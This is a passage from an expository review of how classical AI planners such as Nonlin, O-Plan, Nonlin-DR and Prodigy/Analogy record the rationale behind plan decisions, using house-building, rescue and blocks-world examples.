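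The six steps assume that work hasn't started. If the scaffolding is half built when the builder changes the method, restoring "paint the outside walls" as an untouched task leaves half a scaffold standing, and no painting method includes taking it down. Daniel and Tate recognised this problem and wrote that repairs during execution would need patches that don't match any decomposition in the domain model. In *Coordinating the activities of a Planner and an Execution Agent*, Tate later credited decision graphs with suggesting where and how much to replan, but found no comprehensive study of how to use a plan's dependencies across planning, monitoring and repair.

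### Reading the graph as an auditor

The decision graph is most useful to someone who wants to know what would happen if they reversed a choice. For example, a builder comparing painting methods might see only the money saved by dropping the scaffolding. The graph links that choice to the work on the gutters, which would then need its own scaffolding, so the change might not save anything.

A decision graph is much less useful for finding out why the planner made the choice. None of the pointers in Daniel's nodes lead to the rejected options or to the costs that Nonlin compared. Hayes's travel program came a little closer, because each decision node named the routine that made the choice, such as the one for picking a train time, but the name doesn't explain the routine's result. In Croft's version of the Paris journey, the first plan kept the traveller in Calais from 19.30 until 08.02 the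 next morning, although the second plan used a train at 21.00. The graph doesn't show whether the program had considered that train the first time.

A choice can also depend on something that the graph doesn't link to it. Suppose a fast way of installing the wiring costs £600 more than a slow one but shortens the project by three days. If overhead is £300 a day, the fast method saves £900, so it's worth choosing. If a late kitchen delivery then holds up the whole project for a week, finishing the wiring early may no longer save any time, and the extra £600 would be wasted. The wiring doesn't need anything from the kitchen, so no pointer connects the delivery to the choice of wiring method, and someone checking the graph wouldn't see that the reason for the choice had gone.

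Undoing a decision also deletes its record. The robot goes through Room 4 because Door 1 is locked, but the system removes d2 when it abandons the first route. The repaired plan's graph therefore shows the decision to use Room 4 but not the earlier attempt. An auditor who wants to know about failed attempts needs a separate history.

### From decisions to beliefs

Polyak and Tate say that early work on planning dependencies inspired truth maintenance systems, which apply the same idea to any of a program's beliefs. In *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester (1990) describes Jon Doyle's MIT system as an independent module that maintained beliefs for general problem solvers.

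In a truth maintenance system, a program stores a justification with each belief it derives, listing the other beliefs that support it. "The plasterers can start on Tuesday" might rest on "the wiring will be finished on Monday" and "the plasterboard has arrived". Other beliefs are assumptions that the program holds until something contradicts them. When a contradiction appears, the program traces the justifications back to the assumptions behind it, drops one of them and updates the beliefs that depended on that assumption. In *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, Doyle (1977) called this dependency-directed backtracking and reported that it performed far better than traditional backtracking.

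Daniel's graph has a fixed set of links between decisions and parts of the plan. But a justification can include any belief, so a planner could record that it chose the fast wiring because wiring was delaying the project. If that stopped being true, the system could flag the choice for review. The planner's author would still have to program it to record the reason.

Doyle and Wellman (1990), in *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, proposed a planner that would attach a reason to every decision. The reason might be that the planner had shown that plans without the choice were no better, or that the plan could not be executed without it. The choice might fill in a detail that the execution system requires, such as the destination of a shipment. Otherwise, it would be a default that the planner uses in certain conditions. Each reason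 would also list the beliefs, preferences and earlier decisions behind it. An auditor could then see at least the general type of reason for a choice, which Daniel's nodes don't include.

Doyle and Wellman also acknowledged problems with existing truth maintenance systems. These systems required a program to register every piece of information that might change, down to the smallest inference. Commercial toolkits for building expert systems often included a truth maintenance system, but developers often left it unused. A single revision could require reconsidering every belief, even if very few changed. The systems also chose which assumption to drop without any information about which choice would be better.

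Their solution was to record only some of the reasons and to revise a part of the plan only when the expected benefit outweighed the effort. In their example, a manufacturer plans to send parts from San Diego to Los Angeles and fly them on to Detroit. If there is a problem in San Diego, the manufacturer can get similar parts from San Francisco. The Los Angeles site doesn't need advance notice, as long as the parts arrive with the right shipping orders. If the source changes several times, updating the Los Angeles plan each time would be wasted work.

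This is a sensible way to run a large operation, but it makes the records harder to audit. The Los Angeles plan may still name San Diego as the source, and a link between two parts of the plan may be missing only because nobody thought it worth recording.

### When a decision graph is unnecessary

Nonlin's largest application, the annual turbine overhaul, did not use a decision graph. Daniel and Tate had looked for a job in which the plan would differ each year but the planner would have few choices to make.

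A turbine has one high-pressure section, one intermediate-pressure section and two low-pressure sections. Engineers can overhaul each section independently, except for one alignment check along the whole length of the rotor. Within a section, they remove layers of covers and the rotor to reach the components, then put everything back. The work varies from year to year because they overhaul different components each time, and each component has different types of overhaul.

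The users made all of these choices. Whenever Nonlin reached an optional piece of work, it asked them whether to include it and then worked out the consequences, such as which covers had to come off. Each clash also had only one possible repair, so Nonlin made no choices of its own that it might later need to change. Daniel and Tate therefore concluded that a decision graph was unnecessary.

The number of actions in a plan is therefore a poor guide to whether dependency records are worth keeping. The records saved work on a trip to Paris with seven decisions, but would have saved none on a turbine plan with 750 nodes. They are most useful when the planner makes choices that may turn out to be wrong and then does a lot of work that doesn't depend on those choices. It is less clear how much time the graph would save in practice. Croft thought Daniel's version was almost certainly a considerable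 improvement on ordinary backtracking, but gave no measurements.

Daniel and Tate were considering what the planner needed to find a plan. Someone reviewing the overhaul would still want to know what the engineers had decided, and Nonlin recorded some of those decisions misleadingly. If a user declined optional work, such as fitting new blades to the rotor, Nonlin marked "rotor rebladed" as already true at the start of the plan. The goal then became a phantom, like any other goal that needed no action. A reviewer could not tell from the goal structure whether the rotor already had new blades or the engineers had decided to leave the old ones in for another year.

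## O-Plan's constraint model and its annotations

Nonlin repeated a fixed loop, decomposing tasks and repairing clashes until only actions remained. Its successor, O-Plan (the Open Planning Architecture), works from a list of outstanding issues and keeps that list inside the plan, so a reader of an unfinished plan can see what the planner still has to do. *O-Plan* (2014), a poster from Edinburgh's Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute (AIAI), dates the project from 1984 to 1999. During those years the group came to describe everything in a plan as a constraint. The group's later work added notes that record which issue led to each part of the plan.

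### An agenda inside the plan

O-Plan starts with a complete but flawed plan. In Currie and Tate's version of the house example (*O-Plan*, 1991), the first plan has only a start node, a finish node, and the task BUILD HOUSE between them. The flaw is that BUILD HOUSE is not an action. O-Plan removes flaws one at a time, often creating new ones, and stops when none are left.

The plan state holds all this. Tate, Drabble and Kirby (1994), in *O-Plan2*, divide it into the network of tasks, the plan rationale and the agenda, which lists the flaws, also called issues. The rationale consists of Nonlin's two tables, the goal structure and the table of effects. Each kind of issue has its own handler, which the Edinburgh group called a knowledge source.

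| Issue on the agenda | What the handler does |
|---|---|
| A task that is not yet an action | Chooses a method and adds its subtasks |
| A condition with no supplier | Finds an action that supplies it or, for some types of condition, adds one |
| A new effect | Records it and looks for clashes |
| Several possible orderings | Chooses between them |
| An object not yet chosen, such as which lorry to use | Narrows the options or picks one |
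| A request from the user | Lets the user look through the plan and change some priorities |

Each cycle deals with one issue. Suppose O-Plan has already decomposed DECORATE and INSTALL SERVICES, and the agenda includes the condition "painted", which the final electrical work needs.

1. Pick an issue. The controller takes this condition from the agenda. Its priority depends on the type of issue and how much choice it leaves.
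2. Choose a way to handle it. The handler checks whether "painted" holds when the final electrical work starts. The check can return yes, no or maybe, and a maybe comes with the changes that would turn it into a yes. The plan doesn't yet set an order between the two jobs, so the result is maybe, and the suggested change is to paint first.
3. Change the plan. The handler adds the ordering and an entry in the goal structure. If several changes would have worked, it could have put the choice on the agenda as a new issue.
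4. Check the constraints. Separate routines keep track of times, resources, objects and conditions. If painting first pushes the electrical work past its deadline, the handler marks the plan as unworkable, and the controller turns to an alternative that it saved earlier.

O-Plan also uses the time routine while looking for possible changes, so it can rule out an ordering that would break a deadline before any handler tries it. Handling one issue can also make another out of date, since a new ordering may happen to separate two other jobs that were about to clash.

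This design is useful for explaining plans because O-Plan makes every change, including each added action, while handling a particular issue. But O-Plan removes each issue from the agenda after handling it, so the agenda of a finished plan is empty and can't help explain where the actions came from.

O-Plan's goal structure records slightly more than Nonlin's did. Currie and Tate's entries have the form ⟨how, what, from, to⟩, so the entry for the scaffolding might read ⟨by linking, scaffolding erected, [4], 6⟩. "By linking" means that the planner met the condition by ordering node 6 after node 4, which supplies it. This suggests that node 4 was already in the plan rather than added for node 6.

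Keeping the agenda in the plan state also lets a person save a half-finished plan and resume it later, though Tate and colleagues add that this works only if the planner still has the same methods and handlers. AIAI's *O-Plan Architecture Guide* describes sending part of a plan, along with its unresolved issues, from the planner to the system that executes it. The receiver has to know where the new part fits. The sender can give a clock time, such as nine o'clock on Tuesday, but AIAI points out that this gives the receiver little information about the intention behind it. A site manager who has only the time can't tell whether the painters are waiting for plaster to dry or are simply free on Tuesday. AIAI considered describing the position in terms of the receiver's goal structure, but left this for future work.

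### Issues, nodes, orderings, variables and auxiliary constraints

Tate called the model behind O-Plan's plans I-N-OVA, pronounced "innovate". He introduced it in *Characterising Plans as a Set of Constraints* (1995) and gave a tidier account in *Representing Plans as a Set of Constraints* (1996). The letters stand for issues, nodes, orderings, variables and auxiliary constraints. These examples apply them to the house:

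| Part | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | What the planner must still deal with | DECORATE still needs decomposing |
| Node | What the plan includes | The plan includes painting |
| Ordering | When things happen | Painting ends before varnishing begins |
| Variable | Which objects the plan uses | The gutter job uses the same scaffolding as the painters |
| Auxiliary: condition | What must be true | The scaffolding stays up until the gutters are finished |
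| Auxiliary: resource | What the work uses | The site never has more than two bricklayers at once |
| Auxiliary: authority | Who must approve or control the work | The inspector approves the wiring before anyone covers it |

An auxiliary constraint can apply at one moment, such as the start of a job, or over part of the plan, as the scaffolding condition does. Tate gave orderings and variables their own letters because other constraints often refer to them. For instance, a limit on bricklayers involves particular people and times.

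Tate counts an issue, which is an unfinished job, as a constraint because it implies constraints that the planner will add later. The group had previously called these items agenda entries, flaws, to-do list entries and "pending processing requirements". It settled on "issues" in 1994 because the word covers opportunities as well as problems.

The six actions of DECORATE show what it means for a plan to be a set of constraints. Without ordering constraints, they could run one at a time in 6! = 720 sequences, but the constraints in the full house plan allow only two. The constraints that remain at the end are the plan, and whoever carries it out can choose either sequence.

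Adding an action node to a plan raises new questions, such as when the action starts and who does it, whereas adding an ordering only narrows the answers to questions already in the plan. Tate therefore distinguished between issues that can lead to new actions and issues that cannot.

Tate submitted the 1996 paper to a journal that published its reviews, and an anonymous referee complained that it never defined "constraint", so almost anything would fit the model, including programs that configure equipment or diagnose faults. Tate replied that this generality was intended, and pointed to a configuration program built at Edinburgh that fitted the model naturally. The referee also asked whether the model could show how the objects in one planner's plans correspond to those in another's. Tate answered that it could, "perhaps for a future paper". The referee had a point, because the model specifies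 what kinds of thing a plan contains but not the language for stating them, so two groups could both adopt I-N-OVA and still be unable to read each other's resource constraints.

### Resources and authority as reasons

Nonlin's goal structure explains actions and orderings through conditions, but many real plans also have reasons of other kinds. If a builder has two houses to plaster and one crew of plasterers, one house has to wait. Neither job supplies a condition for the other or undoes anything, so the goal structure has no entry to explain the delay. A resource constraint explains the delay by recording that both jobs need the same crew, although it doesn't explain which house goes first.

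Inspecting the wiring is a harder case because it doesn't change the wiring. Unless whoever wrote the methods included "wiring approved" as a condition, no entry shows that the plan needs the inspection. Tate's early suggestion of trimming every action that supplies no condition would then remove it. In I-N-OVA, the inspection supplies the authority to close the wall.

Tate added these reasons through his Triangle Model of an activity, in which time runs from left to right and decomposition from top to bottom. The left side lists the conditions, resources and authority the activity needs, and the right side lists the effects, resources and authority it provides. A planner can start at the top to find a way to decompose a task, or at the right to find an activity that provides something the plan lacks. Tate wrote that O-Plan's richer model could express rationale in terms of resource use and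 supply, or the need for authority and its delegation, as well as conditions and effects.

An earlier description from AIAI compares the triangle with IDEF, a diagramming method that systems engineers use. IDEF diagrams have arrows for control and for resources going into an activity, but no direct way to distinguish the kinds of output or show where each is meant to go. Experienced modellers put this information in labels and notes. An output's destination is often the reason for the activity, so a diagram without those notes would omit much of the rationale.

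O-Plan's software was less complete than the model. Its resource table lists changes to a stock at particular times, such as a fall in the number of bricks when bricklaying starts. Tate and colleagues reported in 1994 that the resource routine still used its original scheme, which covered resources that actions only consume. Resources that actions can produce, or that can replace one another, such as money and fuel, were difficult to handle because they gave the planner many more choices.

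A table of stock levels also links a step to its purpose more loosely than a goal structure entry does. If two deliveries bring 5,000 bricks each and the walls need 8,000, the plan needs both deliveries, but no particular brick has to come from either. Someone who wants to know what the second delivery is for has to remove it from the plan and check whether the stock runs short.

### Tate's case for intelligible planning

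Tate described plans this way so that people and programs could work on the same plan. If a builder adds the constraint that nobody may paint before Thursday, O-Plan can treat it like an ordering that one of its handlers added. The builder doesn't need to understand how O-Plan searches or give it a reason for preferring Thursday.

In *Intelligible AI Planning* (2000), Tate argued that fully automatic "black box" planners are unacceptable in many situations. He thought HTN planning offered a better framework because people can follow it. The planner handles an issue, checks that the plan still respects the constraints, and moves on to the next. Powerful search programs can still do much of the planning, but each solves a limited problem within a process that people understand. In a plan for building a house, such a program might only schedule the plasterers.

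The argument also draws on Gary Klein's studies of firefighters, military commanders and others who make decisions under pressure. These people rarely compared many options. They usually recognised a workable course of action and adapted it as things changed, deliberating mainly when a situation was new. Tate matched Klein's observations to techniques in O-Plan. Experts use familiar procedures of about five to eight steps, which resemble methods, fill in only enough detail to establish that a plan is possible, and accept the first plan that meets the essential requirements.

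Klein wrote back that he felt a strong kinship with the project but was worried about how Tate would carry it out. He wrote that the discipline of AI might help people understand the experts' strategies in more detail, but might also prevent Tate from using them. Klein agreed with Tate's slogan, "Search and you're dead". Tate explained that he meant unconstrained search, since all of his own planners relied on sophisticated search.

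Klein's studies give some reason to think that people would find hierarchical plans natural, but they did not test whether people understood O-Plan's plans. Currie and Tate reported that users of the early O-Plan could take over as many of the planning cycles as they liked, but even experienced users found it very difficult to take effective control because the planning process was so complex. A person may understand every constraint on a list and still be unable to predict what changing one will do.

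### A shared format for plans

If a common model lets people and programs share a plan, it should also let organisations share plans. *Roots of SPAR* (Tate, 1998) describes an attempt at this. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Air Force Research Laboratory wanted a Shared Planning and Activity Representation (SPAR) for their research programmes. A previous format, KRSL, had been too rigid and excluded much of what planning researchers were already doing. By 1998 there were also separate formats for business processes, manufacturing and military plans, and SPAR drew on these as well as on I-N-OVA.

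SPAR began with a short set of definitions. A plan specifies activity meant to achieve one or more objectives, which can have criteria for judging how well the plan meets them. An activity takes place over an interval and may decompose into smaller activities. A constraint expresses something that must hold.

These definitions let a recipient see a plan's overall purpose and which constraints apply to it. They don't include issues or a way to record which decision introduced an activity. Organisations could therefore exchange a plan in this core format without its planning history.

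### How the last A came to mean annotations

O-Plan's successor at Edinburgh, the I-X programme, applied the same ideas to designs and other products as well as plans. The model's name changed along with its scope, and by the time of Tate (2001) it was called I-N-CA, for issues, nodes, and critical and auxiliary constraints.

A critical constraint is one that several parts of the system need to share. Suppose one routine manages cranes and another manages times. If the plan has two lifts and only one crane, the lifts can't overlap, so the crane routine returns "maybe" with two orderings, either of which would prevent the overlap. Both routines have to interpret orderings, so orderings are critical constraints. The crane limit is auxiliary because only the crane routine has to interpret it.

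Tate (2003), in *Coalition Task Support using I-X and &lt;I-N-C-A&gt;*, explains the final change. The distinction between critical and auxiliary constraints still mattered, but it became a detail within a single C for constraints, and the last A now stood for annotations. Tate writes that the model had always allowed annotations on any of its components, but those that capture the rationale for the whole plan became more prominent as the group worked more on cooperation and communication with people.

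In *&lt;I-N-C-A&gt;* (2003), Tate describes some practical situations in which people raised or answered issues and decided which new nodes to add, while programs found consistent solutions to the detailed constraints. Both added annotations to record the rationale for their decisions, so a plan could contain reasons that no planning program could have worked out, such as an engineer's distrust of a particular supplier.

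Tate was also experimenting with writing issues as questions. An issue such as "decompose the painting task" was easy to confuse with the painting task itself, because both described something to do. The question "How should we paint the house?" is clearly for the planner, not the painters. Later definitions of the annotations still described issues as actions that the planner performs on the plan.

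### The form of an annotation

Wickler, Potter and Tate (2006), in *Recording Rationale in &lt;I-N-C-A&gt; for Plan Analysis*, define a plan as four sets, (*I*, *N*, *C*, *A*):

- *I* is the set of unresolved issues. Examples are refine(*a*), which means that the planner must decompose task *a*, and achieve(*p*, *τ*), which means that it must make fact *p* true at time *τ*.
- *N* is the set of tasks, both compound ones such as rescue(*ip*), for rescuing an isolated person *ip*, and actions such as fly(*ac1*, *loc1*, *loc2*), for flying aircraft *ac1* from one place to another.
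- *C* is the set of constraints. For example, before(*v*₁, *v*₂) orders two times, and cond(*p*, *v*) requires a fact to hold at a particular time.
- *A* is the set of annotations.

A plan counts as a solution only when *I* is empty. An annotation can be an informal note, but one that records the planner's rationale has the form

*l*ₐ : *r*(*l*ₚ:*O*, *l*ₘ:*M*, *O*₁, …, *O*ₙ)

Here *O* is the object the planner added, *M* is the resolved issue that led to it, and *O*₁ to *O*ₙ are any other objects involved in the reason. The predicate *r* gives the type of reason, and each *l* is a label. The labels are needed to distinguish otherwise identical actions in a plan, such as the same flight made twice.

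Because the annotation includes *M*, it still records the issue after the issue has left *I*. It therefore supplies information missing from O-Plan's empty agenda.

Wickler and colleagues define two predicates in detail:

- naap(action, achieve issue, fact) records that the planner added an action to make a fact true. The fact must be the one in the issue, and it must match one of the action's effects.
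- nadi(action, refine issue, method) records that an action came from decomposing a task. The method must be one that can decompose that task.

A program can check these requirements. For instance, it could reject any naap annotation that gives a flight to *loc3* as the way to get an aircraft to *loc2*. But it could not detect an annotation that gives a possible reason instead of the planner's real one.

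### A rescue with two flights

Wickler and colleagues use rescue and fly as separate examples. The plan below is a constructed example that combines them to show how the two predicates work together. The aircraft starts at *loc1*, and the isolated person is at *loc2*.

1. The plan begins with the task n1: rescue(*ip*) and the issue i1: refine(n1).
2. The planner chooses a method called air_rescue, which has two actions. The crew winches the person aboard (n2) and then flies back to *loc1* (n3). The aircraft has to be at *loc2* when the winching starts, at time *t*, so the planner adds a new issue, i2: achieve(at(*ac1*, *loc2*), *t*).
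3. Nothing in the plan gets the aircraft to *loc2*, so the planner adds the outward flight (n4). This resolves i2 and leaves no issues.

The planner stores one annotation for each action:

| Label | Predicate | Action added | Issue resolved | Supporting object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | nadi | n2: winch(*ac1*, *ip*, *loc2*) | i1: refine(n1) | air_rescue |
| a2 | nadi | n3: fly(*ac1*, *loc2*, *loc1*) | i1: refine(n1) | air_rescue |
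| a3 | naap | n4: fly(*ac1*, *loc1*, *loc2*) | i2: achieve(at(*ac1*, *loc2*), *t*) | at(*ac1*, *loc2*) |

Written out in full, the last row is

a3 : naap(n4:fly(*ac1*, *loc1*, *loc2*), i2:achieve(at(*ac1*, *loc2*), *t*), at(*ac1*, *loc2*))

The annotations show that the two flights, which look alike in the list of actions, are in the plan for different reasons. The return flight is part of the method, so it stays in the plan wherever the aircraft starts. The outward flight is there only to get the aircraft to *loc2*, so a planner could leave it out if another aircraft were already there. No naap annotation would then be appropriate, because the planner would have resolved i2 using a fact that was already true. Wickler and colleagues note that, for this reason, the same kind of issue can need different predicates.

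The three annotations don't fully explain the outward flight. A reader learns from a3 that the aircraft had to be at *loc2* at time *t*, but not that this had anything to do with a rescue. Wickler and colleagues allow similar annotations for the issues and constraints that a method introduces. If the planner adds one to record that i2 came from air_rescue, the reader can trace the reasons from the flight to i2, then to i1 and the rescue. Wickler and colleagues also suggest a separate annotation for the ordering that puts the flight before *t*.

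In Nonlin, a complete explanation of an action needed both the goal structure and the pointer to the parent task. The annotations record both kinds of reason in the same form, and nadi also includes the method. But naap records only why the planner first added an action. If the planner later decides to use the outward flight to deliver medical supplies to *loc2* as well, a3 still contains only the original issue. Someone who cancelled the rescue and relied on a3 might cancel the flight too and leave the supplies behind. The conditions and effects in *C* would show the second use, so the annotations work best alongside a goal structure.

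### A plan that carries its own reasons

Wickler and colleagues' main claim is that someone who knows nothing about the planning algorithm can understand a plan's structure from its annotations. A rescue coordinator can use them to find out why the aircraft is flying to *loc2*, even if the planner is unavailable or has been replaced. The coordinator still needs to know what "air_rescue" and "fly" mean, which the domain model defines.

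Wickler and colleagues also expected the annotations to help when one person or program asks another to do something. A pilot told to fly to *loc2* may want a reason before agreeing, and the annotations can supply it with the instruction. They compare this to proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it is safe to run, which the recipient can check. The annotations give less assurance, because the pilot can check only that the flight would get the aircraft to *loc2* and has to trust the sender that someone there needs rescuing.

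Wickler and colleagues also suggest using the annotations to find old plans that suit a new situation, recover from failures and learn from them. The reasons stored with an old plan could show that it relied on an assumption people now know to be false. They describe their approach as a framework and a tentative step towards a full set of rationale types. They report no tests of the approach for any of these uses and give no procedure for updating annotations when a planner undoes part of a plan.

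They deliberately left out why a planner chose one way of refining a plan over another. They thought this information would be very useful but belonged in a separate structure, and doubted that a planner working by trial and error could usually supply it in a meaningful form. In the rescue plan, a1 and a2 identify air_rescue as the method. If a boat could also have reached the isolated person, none of the annotations would show whether the planner had considered using one.

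## Why one decomposition was chosen over another

A record of why a planner sent an aircraft to a rescue rather than a boat has to include the boat as an option and a reason for not using it. Designers have the same problem when they hand their work to someone else, so Polyak and Tate used a notation from design research to record decision rationale.

### Questions, options and criteria

The notation is called Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC). *Questions Options Criteria*, by MacLean, Young and colleagues, presents it as a way to reason about a design and explain it to colleagues or later maintainers. A question is an issue the designers must settle, an option is a possible answer, and a criterion is a consideration for or against an option.

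Take the builder's choice between fast and slow wiring, where the fast method costs £600 more but finishes the house three days sooner.

| How should we install the wiring? | Costs less to install | Finishes the house sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Fast method | Against | For |
| Slow method | For | Against |

If a late kitchen delivery holds up the project, someone reading this record can see that the argument for the fast method was finishing sooner, and check whether that still applies. The record doesn't show how the builder weighed three days against £600, because the notation only marks each criterion as for or against.

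Polyak, in *Applying Design Space Analysis To Planning* (1998), defines the structure as a set of questions, a set of options and a set of criteria, with three relations between them:

- alt(*O*, *Q*) means that option *O* is a possible answer to question *Q*.
- a⁺(*C*, *O*) means that criterion *C* supports option *O*, and a⁻(*C*, *O*) means that it counts against it.
- s(*Q*, *O*) means that question *Q* arises from option *O*. For example, choosing the fast wiring might raise the question of which electricians are free this week.

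The notation closely fits how O-Plan works. Each issue on the agenda becomes a question, and the possible methods, orderings or objects become its options. A criterion might be that one method ties up fewer resources than another.

Listing the options is useful even when few criteria are recorded. As the University of Cape Town's *MSc-IT Study Material* points out, if someone later finds an apparently better solution, the record shows whether the designers rejected it or never considered it. Nonlin's decision graph can't show this difference.

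Polyak chose QOC partly for its simplicity, citing a study in which designers needed little training to use it. Other notations, such as Lee's DRL, can express more. Polyak and Tate expected realistic planning problems to require a more expressive notation, which would be somewhat harder to use.

### Nonlin-DR and the Sussman anomaly

Polyak tried the idea by adding a QOC recorder to a version of Nonlin from the University of Maryland. The resulting planner, Nonlin-DR (for "design rationale"), records a small graph of choices for each item it takes from the agenda, and a person can browse the graphs once the plan is complete.

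Polyak's example is the Sussman anomaly, a classic puzzle with three blocks, A, B and C. At the start, A and B are on the table, and C is on A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Only one block can move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

A planner that finishes one goal before starting the other can't solve the puzzle efficiently. If it puts A on B first, it has to take A off again to move B. If it puts B on C first, A is at the bottom of the pile and can't be moved. The efficient plan is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B, which interleaves the work on the two goals.

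Polyak shows these choices from Nonlin-DR's record:

| Type of choice | Options | Recorded reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select issue | Work on "A on B" or "B on C" | First in the list | "A on B" |
| Resolve issue | Use a fact that already holds, decompose, backtrack or fail | A isn't on B yet, and a method matches the goal | Decompose |
| Select schema (method) for "A on B" | One method | No alternative | That method |
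| Select schema for "A is clear" | Move C onto B or onto the table | First in the list | Table |
| Resolve conflict | Move B onto C before A onto B, or move A onto B before clearing B | First in the list | B onto C first |

In the fourth row, both options use the same method but move C to different places. Nonlin-DR chose the table only because that version came first in the list. Polyak calls this "rather fortunate", since otherwise the plan would have moved C onto B and then to the table.

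So there is a good reason to put C on the table, but Nonlin-DR's choice wasn't based on it. The record is accurate, but it would not help anyone understand why the plan is good. The last row has the same problem. If A went onto B before B was clear, A would have to come off again, but Nonlin-DR chose the better order without comparing the two.

The second and third rows contain real reasons. Anyone can confirm from the starting position that A isn't on B, and from the domain model that only one method fits. In both cases the planner had no other workable option.

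An empty reason can still be useful because it shows the domain modeler that the plan's efficiency depends on the order of a list, so a seemingly harmless reordering could make the plan worse. Polyak also suggested using the record to find mistakes in the model. For example, if "onto the table" never appeared among the places to put C, the modeler would know where to look for the error.

Empty reasons can also make the record larger without making it more informative. In Polyak and Tate's made-up example, the planner has six issues waiting and always takes the first. It records one link in favour of that issue and five against the others, but all six links express the same rule.

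Polyak acknowledged that the blocks offer few interesting alternatives and that this version of Nonlin uses very basic criteria. A planner with better criteria would produce a better record, because QOC can only store the criteria the planner applied. For example, O-Plan estimates the cost of decomposing a task in different ways, so a recorder could store the estimates for the chosen method and the alternatives.

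### Justifications that a planner can replay

A planner can also use its recorded reasons to solve new problems. Carbonell (1983) called this derivational analogy. The program retraces the decisions that led to an old solution and checks whether the justification for each one still holds, rather than copying the solution itself.

*Derivational Analogy in PRODIGY* (Veloso and Carbonell, 1993) describes a planner that does this, part of the work that became Prodigy/Analogy. The planner picks an action that would achieve a goal and treats the action's unmet preconditions as new goals, rather than decomposing tasks with methods. But it faces similar choices, such as which goal to work on and which action to use.

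For each decision on the successful path, the planner stores:

- what it chose
- the alternatives, and whether it left them untried or abandoned them because of a particular failure
- why it made the choice, which could be a rule, an old case, guidance from a user or nothing in particular
- which goal or action the choice serves.

Veloso and Carbonell illustrate this with a rocket that must carry two objects from place A to place B and can't fly back. The planner first tries loading one object and flying to B, but then the rocket can't return for the other. The planner backtracks and loads both objects before flying. When it turns to the second object, it records that it had already tried flying the rocket to B and that this failed because no action could bring the rocket back to A.

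That is a much better reason than "first in the list" because it explains why loading comes before flying, and a person can confirm it by looking at the three actions in the domain. The planner can use it too. Given three or four objects, it checks whether the same failure would still occur and doesn't fly the rocket until everything is aboard.

On average, the planner took 117.5 seconds to solve the four-object problem from scratch and 7.75 seconds with the two-object case as a guide. Solving the two-object problem first took 4.5 seconds, so the total was still only about a tenth as long. The rocket problems were unusually well suited to the method because each one extends the last. In two more complicated domains, machine scheduling and a robot moving between rooms, old cases reduced the search by factors of about 2 and 2.6.

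Veloso and Carbonell's planner reuses as much of an old solution as it can, which saves time but can repeat an old inefficiency. They also described an alternative, which they had not yet built, that would look for better plans by reconsidering arbitrary decisions and retrying failed options whose reason for failure no longer applied. It would need a record that distinguishes arbitrary choices from justified ones. If Nonlin-DR had put C onto B, the words "first in the list" would have marked that choice as one to reconsider.

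### Plans as arguments

Nonlin-DR and Prodigy/Analogy both add reasons to a plan. In *Arguing About Plans*, Ferguson and Allen (1994) proposed making the plan itself an argument that certain actions will achieve certain goals.

Researchers recorded more than 13 hours of conversation between pairs of people planning train schedules. The partners couldn't see each other and spoke through microphones. None of them described a plan by listing its actions in order. They discussed goals, pointed out problems with each other's suggestions, mentioned facts that might help, and left many details unspoken.

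In Ferguson and Allen's model, an argument consists of steps ⟨Φ, *p*⟩, where the premises Φ are a reason to believe the conclusion *p*. The reasoning is defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn it. Two arguments conflict if they contain steps with inconsistent conclusions. One defeats the other if the premises of its conflicting step imply those of the other's, because it is then based on at least the same information. An argument is undefeated only if every argument that conflicts with it is defeated.

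Their example is a shipment of medical supplies that has to reach a port and leave on that day's ship. The ship sails some time between 4:00 and 6:00. A train would get the supplies there at 5:00. A truck would get them there at 3:00 but cost three times as much. Two planners discuss what to do:

1. The first planner proposes the train. The supplies will be at the port at 5:00 and the crew will try to load them, so they will be on the ship.
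2. The second planner objects that the ship might leave at 4:00. If the supplies are at the port but the ship has gone, trying to load them will fail. This defeats the first argument, because it has the same premises plus the absence of the ship.
3. The first planner replies that the ship might not leave until 6:00, in which case loading will succeed. Neither planner's premises now imply the other's, so neither argument defeats the other and the train remains a gamble.
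4. The second planner proposes the truck. It arrives before the earliest possible sailing, so nothing conflicts with this argument and it is undefeated.

The record of this discussion shows that the truck was chosen because the train might miss the ship. It also shows which assumption to check. If the port confirms that the ship will sail at 6:00, the objection to the train no longer applies.

These four arguments leave out cost. The truck is preferable only if the first planner is willing to pay three times as much, and the arguments don't show why that was worthwhile. Ferguson and Allen allow for other reasons to prefer a plan, including resources and time limits, but their example doesn't need them.

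Polyak objected to this model on practical grounds, because a developer would have to recast an existing planning algorithm as a system for building and defeating arguments. Nonlin-DR only needed a recorder added to a planner that already worked. That made it easier to build, but it still took the first option, as Nonlin did. In a planner rebuilt around arguments, the recorded reasons are the ones that determine whether a plan stands.

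*Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (2020) avoids the rebuilding by generating arguments about a plan that an ordinary planner has already produced, again using blocks as its example. These derived explanations can support the claim that moving C to the table is a good step, but they can't show that the planner moved it there for that reason.

### Why a search log seldom explains a choice

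Wickler and colleagues have doubts about recording decision rationale because of the way planners search. A planner that works by trial and error may explore many continuations of an option before giving up on it, and each may fail for a different reason. The log contains all of these failures, but it may be hard to turn them into a meaningful reason for rejecting the option.

Suppose a planner tries the boat before the aircraft and reaches 40 dead ends. The boat arrives after dark in some, runs short of fuel in others, and has no medic on board in the rest. If the planner has tried every continuation, its log is enough to show that the boat won't work with the plan as it stands. But a coordinator who asks why the boat was rejected doesn't want a list of 40 failures, and citing only one would wrongly imply that it explains the other 39.

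An earlier choice may have ruled out the boat. The planner might have already sent the only medic to another rescue, in which case changing that choice would make the boat workable. Veloso and Carbonell gave a similar warning in 1993. Their recorded "cause of failure" explains why the search failed after a certain option, but the option may be only indirectly responsible. Their planner also abandons paths that look unpromising, for example because they are too long, and in those cases the log doesn't show that the option was impossible.

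The objection doesn't always hold. In the rocket example, the failure follows from one fact about the domain, that the rocket can't return, and the same reason proved useful with three and four objects. Some planners in the 1990s went further and combined failures automatically. They reduced each dead end to a small set of constraints that couldn't all hold, then traced these back up the search to the choice responsible for the conflict. This can show that the missing medic has nothing to do with the boat. It doesn't help when the planner stopped at a limit on the plan's length, because there is no contradiction to trace. And if there are 40 separate contradictions, the explanation will still be long.

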